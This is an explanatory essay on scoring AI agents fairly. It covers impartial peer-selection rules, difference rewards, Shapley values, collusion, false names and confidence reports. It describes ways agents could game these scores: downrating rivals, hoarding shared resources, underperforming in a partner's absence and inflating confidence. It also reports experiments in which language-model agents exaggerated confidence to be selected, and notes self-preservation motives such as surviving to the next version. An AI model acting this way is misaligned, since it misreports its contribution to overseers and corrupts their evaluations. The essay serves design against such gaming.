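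The guarantees also improve if the number of winners can vary. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) discusses a rule called plurality with runners-up. In the group of eight, A lost by one vote after honestly nominating B, and could have tied by nominating C. This rule lets both A and B win in either case, so A gains nothing by being dishonest. It would suit a system that can run a second module. Other systems have tighter limits, such as a fixed amount of memory that the chosen modules must fit into. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (Cembrano, Klimm and Merino, 2024) extends a single-winner rule to many such limits, and to nominations of different strengths, with a guarantee of a quarter.

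Alon and colleagues suggest using their rule for academic conferences, where reviewers often have their own papers under review. Cembrano and colleagues mention a more drastic use, in which AI systems vote on which of them are misaligned and should be destroyed. A system at risk of destruction has a reason to accuse another, just as an Athenian who feared exile might have voted to exile whoever else was unpopular. An impartial rule would remove that reason, but it wouldn't make the systems good at recognising misalignment.

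In practice, peer evaluation among language models is usually simpler. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score each other's answers from 1 to 10. The ranking excluded the scores that models gave themselves, which were mostly higher than those from their peers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, peer scores correlated with actual accuracy at 0.90 and self-scores at 0.54.

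This is good evidence for leaving out self-scores, but Margalit and colleagues point out that their ranking is still not impartial, because a model can rise by giving its competitors low scores, as A did in the example of the three modules. No model showed signs of trying this, and none had been told that it would benefit. Models trained to climb such a ranking might learn to do it.

### Scoring an agent by taking it away

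Even an impartial rule only combines opinions. Another approach is to run the team without one agent and see how much worse it does. Suppose a team of A, B and C achieves a result of 10, which falls to 9 without A, 4 without B and 3 without C. A then scores 1, B scores 6 and C scores 7.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea to train large groups of agents, and researchers now call such a score a difference reward. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) calls it the "wonderful life utility" because the score loosely compares the actual result with the result if the agent "had never existed".

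The score gives an agent the right incentive as long as the agent can't affect the number subtracted from the team's result. If A raises the team's result from 10 to 11, the result without A stays at 9 and A's score rises from 1 to 2. Any change A makes to its own score therefore changes the team's result by the same amount. Rewarding every agent with the team's result would also do this, but in a large team each agent's effect is hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

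*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested the difference in a simulation where 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to go out, and crowding spoiled a night.

| Reward for each agent | Average value of the week |
|---|---|
| An equal share of the night's value | 3.25 |
| The value of the whole week | 6.01 |
| The difference the agent made | 13.05 |

The best arrangement was to have six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, so that only one night was overcrowded. Agents with difference rewards found this arrangement. An agent on the crowded night gained nothing by moving, because it would have made a good night slightly worse. With equal shares, an agent gained by joining a good night even though it added nothing, so the agents spread out evenly and overcrowded all seven nights.

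#### Why the scores don't add up

In the team of three, the difference rewards add up to 14, but the result was 10, so the scores can't serve as shares of it. Dividing each score by 14 would make them add up to 1 but bring back the problem with the ratings. Suppose A learns to do part of B's work, so that the team without B achieves 7 instead of 4, while the full team still achieves 10. B's score falls from 6 to 3 and the total falls to 11, so A's share rises from 7 to 9 percent although its own score is still 1.

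The scores add up to too much because B and C need each other. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the credit for such combinations. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

This also requires the result of every smaller team. Suppose A achieves 1 alone, B achieves 2 and C achieves 3. If B joins before C, it adds 2, and if it joins after C, it adds 6. Each happens in half of the orders, so B gets the average, 4.

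| Module | Result without it | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | 14 | 10 |

B and C score 9 points together but only 2 and 3 separately, so 4 points come from their working together. The difference reward credits all 4 to each of them, while the Shapley value splits the 4 equally, giving each agent 2.

The Shapley value requires testing many more teams than difference rewards do. For ten agents, difference rewards need 11 results, one for the full team and ten with a different agent removed each time. The exact Shapley value needs 1,024 results for ten agents and more than a million for 20, although a random sample of joining orders gives an estimate. The two methods also treat redundant modules differently. If either of two identical modules could do the whole job, the difference reward gives neither any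 credit, while the Shapley value gives each half. The difference reward correctly shows that the system could drop one of them, but if a designer read it as advice to drop both, the system could no longer do the job.

#### Who supplies the two numbers?

A difference reward is only as trustworthy as the two results it is calculated from, and if agent A supplies either one, A is scoring itself again. If the team achieves 10 and would have achieved 9 without A, A's score should be 1. If A reports the team's result as 12, its score rises to 3. If A instead estimates that the team would have achieved only 2 without it, its score rises to 8.

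A can also change the second number without lying. Suppose A moves a shared file into its own private memory. The team works as well as before while A is present, but its result without A drops from 9 to 2. A's score rises to 8, and an accurate test would confirm it. To prevent this, the comparison has to undo A's earlier effects as well as its current work. In Wolpert and Tumer's definition, removing an agent resets everything the agent has affected. A designer could approximate this by testing the team without A, starting from a copy of the system saved before A joined.

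Switching modules off at random is a practical way to get both numbers. A scheduler that the modules can't influence might switch A off for a tenth of all tasks and compare the average results with and without it. The choice must be random because if A were off mostly during the hardest tasks, when the system does badly anyway, A would look more useful than it is. eBay did something similar when it stopped buying advertisements in one place but not in another.

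Small contributions take a long time to measure. Suppose results typically vary by 5 points from task to task. After 1,000 tasks, with A off for 100 of them, the estimate of its contribution would have a standard error of about 0.5, so a true contribution of 1 would be hard to tell from zero. Ten thousand tasks would reduce the error to about 0.17. C's contribution of 7 would be clear after switching C off for just 20 tasks in 1,000, which helps because the team loses 7 points on each of those tasks.

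The designer also has to decide how long a module should stay off. If B is off for one task, the other modules may fail because they depend on its output. If it stays off for a week, they may adapt, and its measured contribution will be lower. Some modules, like the attention module in the numerical model, can't be turned off without stopping the whole system, so a scheduler would have to vary their budgets slightly instead.

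### Agents that praise each other

Impartial rules protect against one dishonest agent but not against two that cooperate. Agent A can't improve its chances with its own vote, but it can nominate agent B in return for B nominating A.

Alon and colleagues prove that, with ten agents and one winner, no rule that protects against every colluding pair can guarantee the favourite more than a one in nine chance of winning. Picking at random already gives the favourite one in ten. When there are no nominations, at least two agents, A and B, must have a chance of one in nine or less. Suppose they nominate each other. Because the rule prevents them from both gaining, at least one of them, say A, has no better chance than before. If A then withdraws its nomination of B, A's chance doesn't change, because the rule is impartial. A is now the only agent with a nomination, and its chance of winning is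 still at most one in nine.

The theorem covers only rules that rely entirely on nominations, so a designer can do better with other evidence. For example, praise has no effect on a difference reward. But two modules could still raise each other's scores by working badly in each other's absence. If B does less whenever A is off, the team's result without A might fall from 9 to 6, which would raise A's score from 1 to 4. The scheduler could avoid telling B which module is off, although B might detect that A's output is missing. The scheduler could also occasionally switch off A and B together. If the team then does no worse than it did without A alone, B was contributing nothing while A was off, and someone should find out why.

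### One agent with several names

An agent that can register under several names can use one to nominate another without needing a partner, and an impartial rule will count the vote as independent. Alon and colleagues use web search as an example of agents choosing among themselves, with links between sites as votes. In that setting, anyone who can set up 51 websites can give one of them 50 votes by linking to it from the others.

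An agent can also inflate its difference reward by using false names. Suppose two modules are both necessary for a result of 10, so each scores 10. If one of them registers as two parts, both necessary, each part scores 10 and the module gets 20. The gain is smaller under the Shapley value, but the module's credit still rises from 5 to 6.7.

The remedy is to score owners instead of names. If the scheduler switches off everything with the same owner at once, the split module scores 10 again. Likewise, a voting rule can ignore nominations between names with the same owner. This is easy inside a single program, where the designer decides what counts as a module, but much harder in an open market where strangers can offer their agents' services. A registration fee would make false names more expensive, but an agent would still pay it if an extra name earned more than the fee.

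### Copies of one model as judges

Ten copies of a language model may favour each other even if they have separate names and budgets and never communicate. They share preferences and blind spots, so a copy may overrate another copy's answer for the same reason it would overrate its own, as research on self-preference suggests. If each copy rates all ten, leaving out its rating of itself would remove only a tenth of the ratings.

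The obvious response is to treat all copies as one agent and ignore their ratings of each other. Related models may need the same treatment. The 12 models that Margalit and colleagues ranked included two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the ranking left out only each model's ratings of its own answers. Recalculating the ranking without any ratings between models from the same company would be a useful check.

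Models from different companies can share errors too, since they learn from much of the same text. One of the researchers marked 588 of the answers and found 11 that accepted the question's false claim about a conference. If the judges also believed the claim, they had no reason to mark those answers down. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.61, but judges can agree and still be wrong. The peer scores correlated less strongly with the researcher's marks, at 0.52.

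The best protection is for the designer to mix in questions whose answers are known, because these reveal which judges reward wrong answers. This works for arithmetic, but less well for essays and research plans, which are what people most want help judging.

### What only the agent knows

Ignoring everything an agent reports about itself also discards information, which may include whether its last answer was a guess or whether it found an error nobody else has noticed. Olckers and Walsh (2024) survey ways to prevent manipulation when peers evaluate each other, and note that designers can combine impartial rules with other methods, including rewards for truthful reports.

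The simplest way to use a self-report is to help decide which answers to check. Suppose an auditor can check 20 of a module's 1,000 answers. If the self-report flags answer 712 as correcting a serious mistake, the auditor checks it and gives the module credit only if the correction is right. A false tip wastes one of the 20 checks. The auditor should still choose most of the 20 at random, because if the module chose them all, the auditor would see only its best work.

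A self-report can also be a probability, such as a 60 percent chance that a module's answer is right, and an auditor could later score that forecast. The Brier score, in one common form, is 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A module whose actual estimate is 60 percent has an expected score of 0.76 if it reports 60 percent and 0.67 if it reports 90 percent. The module therefore does best by reporting its actual estimate, provided it gains nothing else from a high report.

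But systems often use reported confidence to decide which answers to use. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show that the Brier score is not enough in that case. Suppose the system uses only answers with a reported confidence above 64 percent. A module that reports 65 percent instead of 60 loses 0.0025 on its Brier score but gets its answer used. If it gains more than 0.0025 from having its answer used, it is better off exaggerating.

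In a test of this, the system selected the two most confident language-model agents from each group of six. When the agents were told that selection would benefit them, their reported confidence rose by about 22 percentage points, and 96 percent of those that could push their reports past the cutoff did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 7 points, but 52 percent still crossed the cutoff.

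Zhou and colleagues' solution first deducts from an agent's payment whatever it gains by being selected. It then charges a selected agent for what the others lose by its selection, and pays it according to an outside check of its answer. Suppose the system can use only one answer, and agent B has reported a 70 percent chance that its answer is right. If agent A believes its own chance is 60 percent but reports 80, A is selected. It pays 0.7 for displacing B and expects to earn only 0.6 from the check, so it expects to lose 0.1. If A really believes 80 percent, it expects to gain 0.1. Adding a Brier score makes an agent's exact belief its best report even when a small exaggeration wouldn't change who is selected.

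The outside checks can be rare. If an auditor checks one answer in ten at random and multiplies the resulting payment by ten, the average payment stays the same, though individual payments vary much more. The auditor must include answers that the system didn't select, and the agents' reports must not affect which answers it checks.

In another experiment, the agents could see the expected payoff of each possible report but still chose their own.

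| Payment rule | Average gap between report and earlier belief | Crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, with selection still beneficial | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Brier score, with the benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| The full method | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Most of the improvement came from cancelling the benefit. The simpler method selected the right pair of agents in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 85.5 percent for the full method. However, agents lose more under the full method when their exaggerations change the selection, which matters if they calculate their payoffs imperfectly.

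Both methods require the designer to know exactly how much the agent values being selected. If the agent also gains something the designer hasn't counted, such as a better chance of surviving to the next version, it again has a reason to exaggerate near the cutoff. Both methods also require answers that somebody can eventually mark right or wrong. The experiment compared each report with what the agent had believed beforehand, so a sincerely overconfident agent would count as honest. The Brier score would reduce such an agent's reward, but the agent would lower its confidence only if it learned from the loss.
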